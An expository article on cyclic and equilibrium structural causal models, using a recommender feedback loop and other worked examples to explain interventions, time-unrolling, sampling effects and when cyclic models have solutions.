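# Cyclic and equilibrium causal models of agents and their environments

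## What is a feedback loop between an agent and its environment, and what do causal graphs assume?

A feedback loop is a chain of cause and effect that returns to where it began. An agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, is part of such a loop whenever its actions change what it later observes. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and controls a heater, which changes the temperature the thermostat measures next. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, lists the thermostat alongside predator and prey populations, gene regulation, and the way income and interest rates depend on each other.

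Most tools for causal reasoning use directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), whose arrows run from cause to effect and never lead back to their starting point. A DAG therefore cannot directly represent a feedback loop. Several workarounds exist, and they can lead to different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes to change part of the system.

### A recommender in two equations

A video recommendation service shows users more of what they like, and its recommendations in turn change what they like. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models this kind of feedback loop. A scoring function estimates how relevant each item is to each user at each moment, and the system displays the highest-scoring items. Users choose items, sometimes from the list and sometimes on their own, and the system retrains as the choices come in.

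Two variables are enough to see the causal problem. Let X be a user's interest in cycling videos and A the amount of cycling video that the service shows, with zero standing for the average user in both cases. Suppose that

X = 0.5A + e_X

A = 0.8X + e_A

One extra unit shown raises interest by half a unit, and one extra unit of interest raises the amount shown by 0.8. The terms e_X and e_A are noise terms. They collect everything else that moves interest or recommendations: a friend who races, say, or a batch of new uploads. For the sums below, both have mean zero and variance 1, and they are independent of each other. Substituting each equation into the other gives

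X = (e_X + 0.5e_A) / 0.6

A = (0.8e_X + e_A) / 0.6

Suppose an analyst records X and A for many users and fits a straight line. The covariance of X and A is 1.3/0.36 and the variance of A is 1.64/0.36, so the slope of X on A is about 0.79. But showing one extra unit raises interest by only 0.5. The line is too steep because the service also shows more cycling to people who were already keen on it.

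The economist Trygve Haavelmo made this point in 1943 about a pair of equations of the same form, and Pearl (2014) retells his argument in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*. A coefficient like 0.5 is the slope one would find in an experiment where somebody (a government, in Haavelmo's example) controls one variable and watches the other, rather than a summary of the data. This was still disputed in 1992, when the statistician Nanny Wermuth and the economist Arthur Goldberger argued over what such coefficients mean, each quoting Haavelmo against the other.

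### Structural causal models and interventions

The two equations form a structural causal model (SCM), which has one equation per variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The causal graph of an SCM has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. So the recommender's graph has the arrows A → X and X → A, which form a cycle.

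The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces these models with a simpler machine, a gas grill:

Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob can be set from 0 to 3, and the other inputs are 0 or 1. If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, then the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. The graph contains less information than the equations. Its arrows show that Flame depends on Gas level and Igniter, but not that Flame is their product.

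A hard intervention, written do(Flame = 1), replaces the equation for Flame with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The encyclopedia suggests doing this in practice with kerosene and a match. The meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. The do-notation distinguishes this intervention from observing a low flame, which, with the igniter pressed, would be evidence that the gas was low.

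In the recommender, do(A = 2) removes the equation for A and leaves X = 1 + e_X. Each unit shown raises interest by half a unit, an effect that the fitted line estimated incorrectly. The intervention also cuts the loop, because interest no longer affects what the service shows. A soft intervention changes a rule without replacing it with a constant. If engineers lower the 0.8 in the service's rule to 0.3, for example, the loop keeps running.

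The grill model is acyclic, meaning that its variables can be listed so that each comes after all of its causes. Given the inputs, we can compute the values in that order. Noise terms are just further inputs, and a probability distribution over them yields one distribution over all the variables. A hard intervention only removes arrows, which never creates a cycle, so the altered model can be solved the same way. Acyclic models are convenient because they have exactly one solution for given inputs, whatever the functions are and whichever variable someone sets.

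A loop removes that guarantee because computing X requires A, which itself depends on X. The recommender's equations have exactly one solution, but in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) point out that other cyclic models have none or several, and that an intervention can cause a model to lose its unique solution.

Kalinin argues that the standard framework depends on the ban on cycles. This is mostly right, since the order of solution, the rules for independence and the usual algorithms for learning graphs from data all rely on it. He also holds that replacing an equation is well defined only if no path leads from the variable back to itself, which seems too strong. Haavelmo's own example was a loop, and Bongers and colleagues define interventions for every SCM, cyclic or not, by treating the equations separately from their solutions.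 One can always replace the equation, but the new set of equations may not have a solution.

### From graphs to data and back

An acyclic graph also implies that certain variables are statistically independent once others are known. In the chain Gas knob → Gas level → Flame, the knob and the flame are correlated, but if you already know the gas level, knowing the knob's position doesn't help you predict the flame. The same is true of a fork, where one variable causes two others. If the gas level also drives a pressure gauge, the gauge and the flame are correlated, but they are independent at any given gas level.

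A collider is a variable where two arrows meet. Here the pattern is reversed, and fixing the variable makes its independent causes dependent. Suppose people press the igniter without regard to the gas, so that Igniter and Gas level are independent. Among the evenings with no flame, the two are dependent, because if somebody pressed the igniter on one of those evenings, the gas must have been off.

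The standard rule for reading independences off an acyclic graph, d-separation, puts these cases together. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either

- the path passes through a non-collider that is in Z, or
- the path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them. When the graph is acyclic and the noise terms are independent of each other, d-separated variables are conditionally independent given Z. Equivalently, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, p(variable | its direct causes). For the recommender, this product is p(x | a) · p(a | x), which in general is not a probability distribution. In many models with cycles, a stricter rule called σ-separation implies conditional independence instead.

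Inferring a graph from data takes further assumptions. One is faithfulness, the assumption that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives cancelling effects as an example of how it fails. Suppose each extra unit of cycling video directly adds 0.3 to a user's clicks but also adds 0.5 to boredom, and each unit of boredom subtracts 0.6 from clicks. The total effect is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The data would show no relation between videos and clicks, even though the graph has two paths from one to the other.

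*Graphical Causal Models*, a page of online notes, describes such a case as an "elaborate conspiracy" among the distributions, which almost any change to them would break up. This argument is reasonable unless something in the system makes the effects cancel, as a thermostat does by adjusting the heater to offset the weather. Pearl notes that no test on the distribution of the observed variables can check faithfulness.

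Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. In the recommender example, the Tour de France would raise both interest in cycling and, through many new uploads, the amount of cycling on offer. A model that leaves the race out violates the assumption, so e_X and e_A are no longer independent. Graphs often mark a hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow.

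Even under all these assumptions, the data may fit more than one graph equally well. Ni's example is a chain X → Y → W with linear effects b and c and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Like the chain, the graphs X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W imply only that X and W are independent given Y, and all three fit the data equally well. Yet raising X by one unit raises W by bc in the chain and has no effect on W in the other two graphs.

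Feedback is another possible explanation for a correlation between a user's interest, X, and the amount the recommender shows, A. If the recommender's noise terms are Gaussian, a model with only the arrow A → X and a slope of 0.79 reproduces the joint distribution of X and A exactly. So does a model with only X → A and a slope of 1.04. The first model implies that each extra unit shown raises interest by 0.79, and the second implies that it has no effect on interest. The true effect is 0.5, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

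### Decisions and utilities

To model an agent, one has to mark what it chooses and what counts as success. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which are acyclic causal graphs with marked decision and utility variables. Arrows into a decision come from whatever the agent observes when it decides. The decision has no equation until the agent adopts a decision rule (also called a policy), a possibly random function from what the agent observes to what it does. An optimal decision rule maximises expected total utility. Once a rule is in place, the model is an ordinary SCM and interventions work as before. In one of their examples, a system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinion, and both affect clicks, which are the utility. Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence,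 such as the user's opinion. The example is close to the recommender above, except that no arrow can run from the changed opinion back to the choice of posts, because the diagram must be acyclic. Their test of whether an agent would gain from observing a variable also leaves out everything the decision affects, because an arrow from any of those variables to the decision would close a cycle.

### Three ways to model the loop, and their history

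There are three main ways to put the missing arrow back. Unrolling the loop gives every variable a separate copy for each time step, so that today's interest affects tomorrow's recommendations and no arrow points back in time. A cyclic SCM keeps the two equations unchanged, with both arrows in the graph. An equilibrium model relates only the values at which the system comes to rest and ignores how it got there.

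Some recommenders do seem to reach an equilibrium, at least in simulation. In a case study in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a new user replaces everyone who leaves a platform, and the system reaches a distribution that persists over later time steps, which suggests a locally stable equilibrium. The feedback loop biases this equilibrium against one group of users, though that group was not under-represented at the start.

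The mathematics is much older than recommenders. The American biologist Sewall Wright was writing causal hypotheses as systems of equations in 1921. Economists had to deal with loops because price and quantity depend on each other, and from the 1940s they wrote such dependence as simultaneous equations. Haavelmo's 1943 paper included a method for using these equations to predict the effect of a policy. If the government adjusts its spending to hold income at some level, the method changes the equation for income and keeps the rest. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this to wiping out the equation, and Pearl traces the modern do-operator to that step.

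In 1953, Herbert Simon asked where the direction of causation comes from if a scientist has only a set of equations, with no arrows. His method, causal ordering, is to find the smallest groups of equations that one can solve on their own, solve them, substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat. A variable solved earlier is a cause of any later variable whose solution depends on it. According to *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026), Simon's original procedure required a great deal of computation, and Nayak found an efficient version in 1995. In the recommender example, the procedure puts X and A in one group because each equation contains both unknowns, so it gives no causal order between them.

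Engineers came to study loops in a different way. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) treated feedback as a principle of control common to machines and animals, and in the 1950s Samuel Mason gave electrical engineers a graph notation in which cycles were ordinary.

The graphical theory of causation that computer scientists and statisticians developed in the 1980s and 1990s mostly used acyclic graphs. *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, by the economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto, argues that such graphs cannot in general handle simultaneous causality, whereas Haavelmo's approach extends to it naturally. Pearl's paper on Haavelmo also uses acyclic graphs, but it notes that the principle of replacing an equation applies to cyclic graphs too, though some computations become harder.

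Work on cyclic causal graphs got going in the 1990s, with Peter Spirtes on linear models in 1994 and 1995, and Pearl and Rina Dechter on discrete models in 1996. Over the past decade or so, Joris Mooij and his collaborators have built much of the general theory. Mooij now argues that even cyclic SCMs are too narrow for some systems at equilibrium, where two ways of setting a variable to the same value can have different effects. Kalinin draws heavily on this work but views cycles differently. In physical systems where influence takes time to travel, he regards a cycle among variables at a single instant as an artefact of leaving time out, and including time makes the graph acyclic.

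## What is gained and lost by unrolling the loop in time?

In a real recommendation service, neither half of the loop acts instantly. The service uses what people watched yesterday to choose what to show today, and today's videos affect what they want tomorrow. Let X(t) be a user's interest in cycling videos on day t, and A(t) the amount of cycling video that the service shows that day. Then

X(t+1) = 0.5A(t) + e_X(t+1)

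A(t+1) = 0.8X(t) + e_A(t+1)

The unrolled graph has a copy of each variable for every day, with arrows from A(t) to X(t+1) and from X(t) to A(t+1). It is acyclic, so all the usual tools apply, including d-separation.

### The recommender day by day

Suppose the noise stays at e_X = 1 and e_A = 0, and the user starts with X = 1 and A = 0.

| Day | X | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
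| 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.12 |

Interest rises only every second day, because a change in interest takes one day to affect the recommendations and another day for the recommendations to affect interest. Each round trip multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so X tends to 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.667 and A to 1.333. These limits also solve the original two equations, which have no dates. Unrolling can also handle systems that never settle. If the product were above 1, interest would grow forever, but the unrolled model would still give exactly one value for each day.

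Constant noise represents permanent influences on a user, such as a friend who races. Now suppose that each day brings fresh, independent noise instead. Let c be the covariance of X and A on the same day, once it has stopped changing from one day to the next. The new noise is independent of everything that happened the day before, so

c = Cov(0.5A(t) + e_X, 0.8X(t) + e_A) = 0.4c

and therefore c = 0. Interest and recommendations are uncorrelated on any given day, although each causes the other. The graph explains why. Its arrows form two separate chains, X(0) → A(1) → X(2) → … and A(0) → X(1) → A(2) → …, and X(t) and A(t) are never on the same one. An analyst who compares consecutive days has no such trouble, since the slope of X(t+1) on A(t) is 0.5 and the slope of A(t+1) on X(t) is 0.8, both of which are the true effects.

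But the zero correlation is fragile. If 0.3 of yesterday's interest carries over to today, the two chains become connected, and the same calculation gives a covariance of 0.4 times the variance of X.

### Agents with states, observations and rewards

The same construction works for agents in general. At each step, an arrow runs from the environment's state to the agent's observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and another runs from the observation to the agent's action. The state and the action both have arrows to that step's reward and to the next state. If the agent has a memory, earlier observations also have arrows to the action.

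Ay and Zahedi (2014), in *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop*, draw a graph like this for robots and animals, without the rewards. Their four variables are the world, the sensor, the controller and the actuator. The agent's body counts as part of the outside world, and *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) draws the boundary in the same place, with only the brain or controller on the inside. Each time step contributes four factors to the joint distribution:

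p(world now | world before, actuator before) × p(sensor now | world now) × p(controller now | controller before, sensor now) × p(actuator now | controller now)

The environment and the body fix the first two factors, while learning can change the last two. Removing the actuator's influence on the world leaves a passive observer, and removing the sensor leaves an open-loop controller, such as a sprinkler on a timer.

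Ay and Zahedi use the graph to ask whether an agent can work out the effects of its own actions without running experiments. Past events influence both the action a and the next sensor reading s, so the plain correlation between them is misleading. But the past influences the action only through the controller's state c, which the agent has access to. This gives

p(s | do(a)) = Σ_c p(s | c, a) p(c)

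The agent predicts the reading separately for each controller state, then averages the predictions, weighting each by how often its state occurs. The proof requires every combination of values to have positive probability, so an agent that always does the same thing in the same state cannot use the formula.

### Intervening for one day or every day

In an unrolled graph, do(A = 2) is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the day. Ryan and Hamaker (2021), in *Time to Intervene*, distinguish a pulse intervention, which sets a variable at one moment, from a press intervention, which holds it for an interval. Their example of a pulse is showing somebody an unpleasant photograph, and their example of a press is having somebody prepare a public speech.

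Suppose the recommender has settled at X = 1.667 and A = 1.333, with the same constant noise as before, and someone sets A to 2.

| Days later | X after setting A for one day | X while A stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 2.00 |

Per unit of A, the one-day intervention raises interest by 0.5 after one day, 0.2 after three and 0.08 after five, with no effect on days two and four. Including the later, smaller effects, the total is 0.5/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83. The sustained intervention keeps interest 0.5 higher per unit of A for as long as it lasts. Its effect does not feed back through the loop, because the service has stopped responding to interest. Only the sustained intervention agrees with do(A = 2) in the model without dates.

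The service could also add one unit a day to the amount set by its rule. Each extra unit then feeds back through the loop, and interest ends up 0.83 higher. So the lasting effect of "one more unit a day" is 0.83 if the service keeps reacting to the user and 0.5 if it doesn't.

For linear systems with more variables, the one-step effects form a matrix B. A one-time change δ then has the effect B^h δ after h steps, as *tSymPerturb converts longitudinal symptom networks into time-indexed intervention strategies* (2026) sets out for psychiatric symptoms. This assumes that B stays the same, which data from only two occasions cannot establish.

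Real recommenders usually run for a while, so they are sustained interventions. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) considers a social network in which a recommender suggests new connections for a limited time. The total effect is the difference, at a chosen date, between the network with the recommender and the same network without it. Part of this effect is indirect, because the suggested links also change which connections people later make on their own.

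### Choosing the step and the sampling rate

The one-day step was an arbitrary choice, and effects can differ with the length of the step. Ryan and Hamaker repeat a classic example in which aspirin's effect on a headache is negligible after two minutes, strong after two hours and gone after a day. They also construct a system of four variables in which anxiety strongly reduces physical discomfort half an hour later but slightly increases it an hour later. Both results are correct, because the matrix of one-hour effects is the square of the matrix of half-hour effects, so each one-hour effect sums the effects along several paths of two half-hour steps. Ryan and Hamaker recommend continuous-time models, where a single matrix of moment-to-moment effects yields the lagged effects for any interval.

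Squaring the recommender's matrix removes the loop, leaving 0.4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An analyst who looks at users only every second day will find that interest depends on past interest and recommendations on past recommendations, with no arrows between the two. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule for a system in which every cause takes one step to act. If one records every u-th step, an arrow from V to W appears exactly when the true graph has a path of u steps from V to W. A double-headed arrow appears between them when a variable at an unrecorded step influences both after the same number of steps. By this rule, the recommender's loop is absent at every even interval and present at the odd ones, with effects of only 0.2 and 0.32 at three days.

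With Gaussian noise, the two-day data look exactly like data from two unrelated variables that each persist from day to day. Hyttinen and colleagues note that such ambiguity is common, even when the sampling rate is known. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that can recover the whole structure by using a variable's later, recorded value as a stand-in for its unrecorded one. This method seems to need variables that persist. In this recommender, interest on an odd day is independent of interest on every even day, so the stand-in would carry no information.

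Recording averages, rather than single days, has the opposite effect and brings the loop back as an apparently instantaneous one. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance*, derive this for linear systems. Take the average of each recommender equation over k days. The right-hand sides then contain averages over a window that starts one day earlier, and these differ from the averages over the same window only by the values at the two ends, divided by k. As k grows the difference disappears, which leaves

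average X = 0.5 × average A + average e_X

average A = 0.8 × average X + average e_A

These are the original cyclic equations. The correlation between interest and recommendations is 0 for single days, 0.64 for two-day averages and close to 0.91 for long averages. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024) likewise describes how delayed causation vanishes and instantaneous dependence appears when the true lag is much shorter than the interval between observations. The economist Clive Granger, whom the paper quotes, called this a well-known explanation in 1988.

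Some loops that appear in coarse data are not real. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei that aggregation can turn a one-way lagged effect into apparent two-way feedback. Aggregation can also weaken real directional patterns. In *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026), the strength of such a pattern in a fast system falls to 0.63 of its original value when summed over two periods, and to 0.014 over ten. In a slow system, it first rises to 1.19 times its original value and then falls to 0.28. So the absence of an effect from monthly data is not enough reason to dismiss it when it appears in daily data.

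### Endless graphs and learned policies

The unrolled graph has no natural end. Modelling one user of the recommender for a year takes 730 variables, and whether one can calculate an effect from observational data may depend on a chain of hidden common causes that began long before the intervention. Jahn, Karnik and Schulman (2025), in *Causal Identification in Time Series Models*, prove that a bounded stretch of the graph is always enough to decide whether the effect can be calculated, provided that the arrows repeat from step to step. The bound depends only on the number of variables per step and the longest lag. For two variables and a lag of one step, their formula gives 2,916 steps, or about eight years at one step per day. This bound is probably much larger than necessary, because the hardest graphs they could construct needed a stretch that grew only in proportion to the number of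 variables.

Learning creates a different difficulty, because the drawing usually treats the agent's decision rule as fixed, but a service that retrains changes that rule, including the 0.8 in the recommender. If it retrains monthly on everyone's data, February's rule depends on everything users did in January, and every recommendation in February depends on that rule. The graph needs a variable for each month's rule, with arrows from all earlier data and to all later recommendations. Users, or separate episodes of a task, are then no longer independent samples. For example, if an experimenter shows extra cycling videos to half the users in January, the other half may see more of them in February. Merging the monthly rules into one variable would make the graph smaller but cyclic, as can happen in mechanised causal graphs.

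### Folding the graph back up

A summary graph merges all the copies of each variable into one. It has an arrow from V to W if V at any time directly affects W at the same or a later time. The recommender's summary graph is X ⇄ A, which is cyclic again, but this cycle means only that each variable affects the other after some delay. Unlike a cycle in a cyclic SCM, it doesn't require the two values to agree at any one instant.

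The cost is that the delays are gone. Suppose that videos change interest on the day people watch them, while the service still takes a day to respond:

X(t) = 0.5A(t) + e_X(t)

A(t+1) = 0.8X(t) + e_A(t+1)

The summary graph is unchanged, but with fresh noise each day, the same-day slope of X on A is now 0.5 instead of zero. Someone who knows only the summary graph can't tell which slope to expect.

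Summary graphs are still useful because people often know what influences what without knowing how quickly. *Towards identifiability of micro total effects in summary causal graphs* (Assaad, 2024) gives conditions under which such a graph is enough to identify a total effect from observational data, even with cycles and hidden common causes.

### A loop that is too fast to unroll

In *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, Kraus (2026) encounters both the problem of choosing a time step and the limits of unrolling when modeling a material that deforms and cracks under load. Damage may make the material relax faster, which changes the strain that causes further damage. Kraus allows arrows within a time step as well as between steps, but requires every loop among the material's internal states to include at least one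 time lag.

Simulated tests of a plate with a hole used five-second time steps. Damage hardly changes in that time, so the data could not show whether relaxation depended on earlier or current damage. When instantaneous loops were allowed, two of five runs split the effect between the lagged and instantaneous arrows, and the total was about the same as in the runs that used only the lagged arrow. Kraus states explicitly that the lag is assumed here.

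A second loop remains instantaneous. Damage weakens the material, the forces in the plate rebalance, the plate deforms, and the new strain causes more damage. When fitting the model, Kraus can cut this loop by using the measured strain as an input. That doesn't work for predictions in an untested climate, because the model must then predict the strain too. This loop could also be unrolled, in line with Kalinin's view that including time removes the cycles. But forces cross a small plate in microseconds, so a five-minute test would need tens of millions of steps. Kraus instead solves the full cyclic system numerically at each five-second step.

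## What does a causal model with a cycle mean, and when does it have a solution?

The equations of a cyclic structural causal model (SCM) describe values that must all fit together at once, without tracking how they change from day to day. There may be one such set of values, many, or none. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general theory.

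In this definition, the noise terms are independent of each other, and an equation may contain any of the variables, including the one on its left-hand side. A solution is a set of random variables that satisfies all the equations with probability 1 while the noise follows its given distribution.

A causal model with a cycle can have infinitely many solutions or none. The equations X = A and A = X have infinitely many, because X can be any random variable as long as A equals it. The equations X = A + 1 and A = X have none. In general, a model has a solution exactly when its equations have one for almost every value of the noise.

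### Why the recommender's slope is too steep

The recommender has exactly one solution, X = (e_X + 0.5e_A)/0.6 and A = (0.8e_X + e_A)/0.6. The 0.6 is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, and dividing by it adds up all the trips around the loop, since 1/0.6 = 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …

The slope of X on A in recorded data is steeper than the true effect of 0.5 because A is correlated with e_X. Since X = 0.5A + e_X, the slope is

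0.5 + Cov(A, e_X) / Var(A) = 0.5 + 1.33/4.56 = 0.79

If the only arrow ran from A to X, A would be independent of e_X and the second term would be zero. In the loop, e_X affects A through interest.

The two noise terms are independent and nothing is missing from the model, so the difference between 0.79 in the records and 0.5 in an experiment does not come from a hidden common cause. In an acyclic model, an analyst could infer a hidden common cause from such a difference, provided the outcome isn't a cause of the variable the experimenter sets. Bongers and colleagues extend this comparison as a test to models with cycles, but only for pairs of variables that are not in a cycle together. They know of no simple test for pairs that are.

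### Solvable but unstable

Now keep the 0.5 and vary the service's coefficient, b. Substituting one equation into the other gives

(1 − 0.5b) X = e_X + 0.5e_A

The table shows what happens for a user with e_X = 1 and e_A = 0, first in the cyclic model and then in the day-by-day process with the same constant noise.

| b | Solution of the cyclic model | Day by day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | X = 1.67, A = 1.33 | settles at the solution |
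| 2 | none | grows by a fixed amount per round trip |
| 3 | X = −2, A = −6 | grows faster and faster |
| −3 | X = 0.4, A = −1.2 | swings more and more widely |

When b = 2, the left-hand side is zero, so a solution requires e_X + 0.5e_A = 0, which has probability zero if the noise is continuous. The two equations describe parallel lines, which meet only if they are the same line.

With b = 3, the cyclic model has exactly one solution, but it's useless as a prediction. It puts interest at −2, as if having a friend who races reduced interest in cycling. Starting from X = 1 and A = 0, interest actually rises to 2.5 on day 2, 4.75 on day 4 and 8.1 on day 6. The process would stay at −2 only if it started exactly there, so a model can be solvable without being stable. For linear models, Bongers and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a solution: all eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix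 must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. This condition also makes the day-by-day process settle, but a model can fail it and still have a unique solution, as the last two rows do.

A negative b describes a service that shows people less of what they already like, perhaps for the sake of variety. With b = −3 the outcome depends on how quickly things adjust. If interest and recommendations jump to their new values every day, they overshoot by more each time. If each moves only a tenth of the way per day, they settle at 0.4 and −1.2. The cyclic equations are the same in both cases and contain no speeds, so they can't distinguish them. (Slowing down doesn't help when b = 3.)

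All four versions give the same result under do(A = 2), because the intervention cuts the loop and b no longer matters. The intervention also gives the model with b = 2 a solution, which it otherwise lacks.

### Two readings of a cyclic equation

One common reading of the values in a cyclic model is that they are the resting point the daily process reaches under constant noise. The other is that they are long-run averages of the process under fresh noise each day. Bongers and colleagues likewise say that cycles can arise from describing a process's equilibrium states or from approximating it over time.

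For the linear recommender, both readings give the same equations, but the meaning of do(A = 2) differs slightly. Under the first, someone holds A at 2 until interest settles. Under the second, A can follow any schedule that is fixed in advance and averages 2.

When an equation is nonlinear, resting values still satisfy it, but averages may not. Suppose that interest depends on the square of the amount shown. A user who sees 1 unit and 3 units on alternate days sees 2 on average, but the average of the squares is 5 rather than 4, so the averages don't satisfy the original equation.

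Both readings require the process to be stable. The equations for averages hold only because the difference between the two ends of the window, divided by the window's length, becomes negligible. When b = 3, that difference grows exponentially, so the averages move further from satisfying the equations.

### Interventions that destroy or create solutions

An earlier version of the theory by Bongers and colleagues has an example with three variables:

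X₁ = X₂ + e₁

X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + e₂

X₃ = −X₁ + e₃

One could read X₁ as interest, X₂ as recommendations and X₃ as a limiter that reduces recommendations for users who are already very interested. The coefficients around the loop between X₁ and X₂ multiply to exactly 1, so the loop would have no solution on its own. With the limiter, there is a solution in which X₃ = −e₁ − e₂. If someone fixes the limiter with do(X₃ = 1), the remaining equations require e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero, so the model no longer has a solution. Fixing the recommendations as well, with do(X₂ = 1), restores a solution, X₁ = 1 + e₁.

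A market can lose its solution in a similar way. Let demand be D = 10 − P and supply S = P, where P is the price, and suppose that the price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. At rest D = S, but this doesn't have the form of an equation for the price. Bongers and colleagues write it as

P = P + (D − S)

This makes the price its own direct cause, which they call a self-cycle. The model has one solution, with all three variables equal to 5. A price cap, do(P = 3), gives a demand of 7, a supply of 3 and a shortage of 4. If the government fixes supply at 8, the price falls to 2. But if it fixes supply at 8 and demand at 5, the price equation becomes P = P − 3, which has no solution. This seems right, since under this rule the price would fall forever. The statisticians Thomas Richardson and James Robins had argued that no SCM could represent this market. Bongers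 and colleagues reply that one can if it allows self-cycles.

Interventions can also create ambiguity. In another of their examples, the first equation amounts to X₂ = X₁² + 1, and the second has a solution only when X₁ = 0, which gives X₂ = 1. The only solution to both is therefore X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1. After do(X₂ = 5), X₁ can be 2 or −2, while after do(X₁ = 3) there is no solution.

### Simple models

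Ruling out such surprises requires checking parts of the model as well as the whole. An SCM is uniquely solvable for a set of variables if, for almost every value of the noise and every value of the other variables, the equations for that set have exactly one solution. In a linear model, this holds when I − B is invertible, where B is the matrix of coefficients among the variables in the set.

A model can be uniquely solvable as a whole but not for some subset of its variables, and the reverse can also happen. The limiter model is uniquely solvable as a whole, but not for X₁ and X₂ alone. In the recommender with b = 2, each equation is uniquely solvable by itself, but the two together are not. A hard intervention replaces some equations with constants, so its result is unique if the model is uniquely solvable for the variables the intervention doesn't set.

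Bongers and colleagues call an SCM simple if it is uniquely solvable for every subset of its variables. All acyclic SCMs are simple, and so are many cyclic ones. Their physical example is a row of weights joined by springs between two walls. With two weights, three identical springs of length 1 and walls 3 apart, each weight comes to rest halfway between its neighbours. The positions therefore satisfy Q₁ = Q₂/2 and Q₂ = (3 + Q₁)/2, which gives Q₁ = 1 and Q₂ = 2. Holding the second weight at 2.5 moves the first to 1.25. For any number of weights, the others have exactly one resting place whichever ones are held still.

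The market isn't simple, because a simple SCM has no self-cycles. The recommender is simple for every b except 2. It is therefore simple at b = 3, where it is unstable, so a simple model isn't necessarily stable either.

A simple SCM has exactly one distribution for the undisturbed system and exactly one after any hard intervention. It also determines the answers to counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened to a particular user under different circumstances. To answer one, we make two copies of every variable, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, and use the same noise in both. If a user has X = 2 and A = 1, then e_X = 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the service had shown this user 3 units, interest would have been 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 = 3.

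One can also remove variables from a simple SCM, an operation known as marginalisation. The idea is to solve the equations for the unwanted variables and substitute the results into the rest. Let G = 2X + e_G be what a user spends on cycling gear, and suppose that nobody measures interest. Substituting X = 0.5A + e_X gives

G = A + 2e_X + e_G

A = 0.4A + 0.8e_X + e_A

The last equation simplifies to A = (0.8e_X + e_A)/0.6, which removes the loop. The smaller model has an arrow from A to G and a noise term, e_X, that affects both. It still gives the right answer for every intervention on A or G. For instance, showing one more unit raises spending by 1, and changing what the user spends has no effect on recommendations. So a feedback loop through an unmeasured variable can look exactly like a hidden common cause.

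Outside the simple class, removing a variable from a model can be impossible. For example, no SCM containing only supply and demand can reproduce the market model. The market model has no solution when supply is fixed at 8 and demand at 5, but a model with only those two variables always has a solution when both are fixed.

The graph of a simple SCM is also easy to interpret causally, because changing one variable can affect another only if a directed path leads from the first to the second. This can fail in other models, as Radford Neal noticed in 2000. In an example from Bongers and colleagues, the equation for X₃ is X₃ = X₃, which allows any value, and the equation for X₄ is X₄ = X₃. The equation for X₂ has a solution only when X₁ = X₃. Setting X₁ to 5 therefore forces both X₃ and X₄ to be 5, although no directed path leads from X₁ to either of them.

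These guarantees cover only hard interventions. Raising the recommender's coefficient from 0.8 to 2, for example, is a soft intervention on a simple model, and the resulting model has no solution. This limitation matters for agents because their designers are more likely to change a decision rule than to replace it with a constant.

### When there are several solutions or none

Pearl's textbook definition of a causal model requires exactly one solution for every value of the background variables. In *Settable Systems*, the economists White and Chalak (2009) object that this requirement rules out some ordinary cases of optimisation and learning. Games with several equilibria raise a similar difficulty.

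White and Chalak's main example is a program that predicts Y from X with the formula α + βX and chooses α and β to minimise the average squared error. Suppose that X is always 2 and Y is 6 on average. If someone fixes β, the best α is 6 − 2β. If someone fixes α, the best β is 3 − α/2. These two equations describe the same line, so they have infinitely many solutions and Pearl's definition doesn't apply. White and Chalak also consider a more general version that Joseph Halpern analysed in 2000, which permits several solutions or none. They find that it covers the example but can't support the causal statements they want to make, because it lacks a function that gives each variable's value after an intervention.

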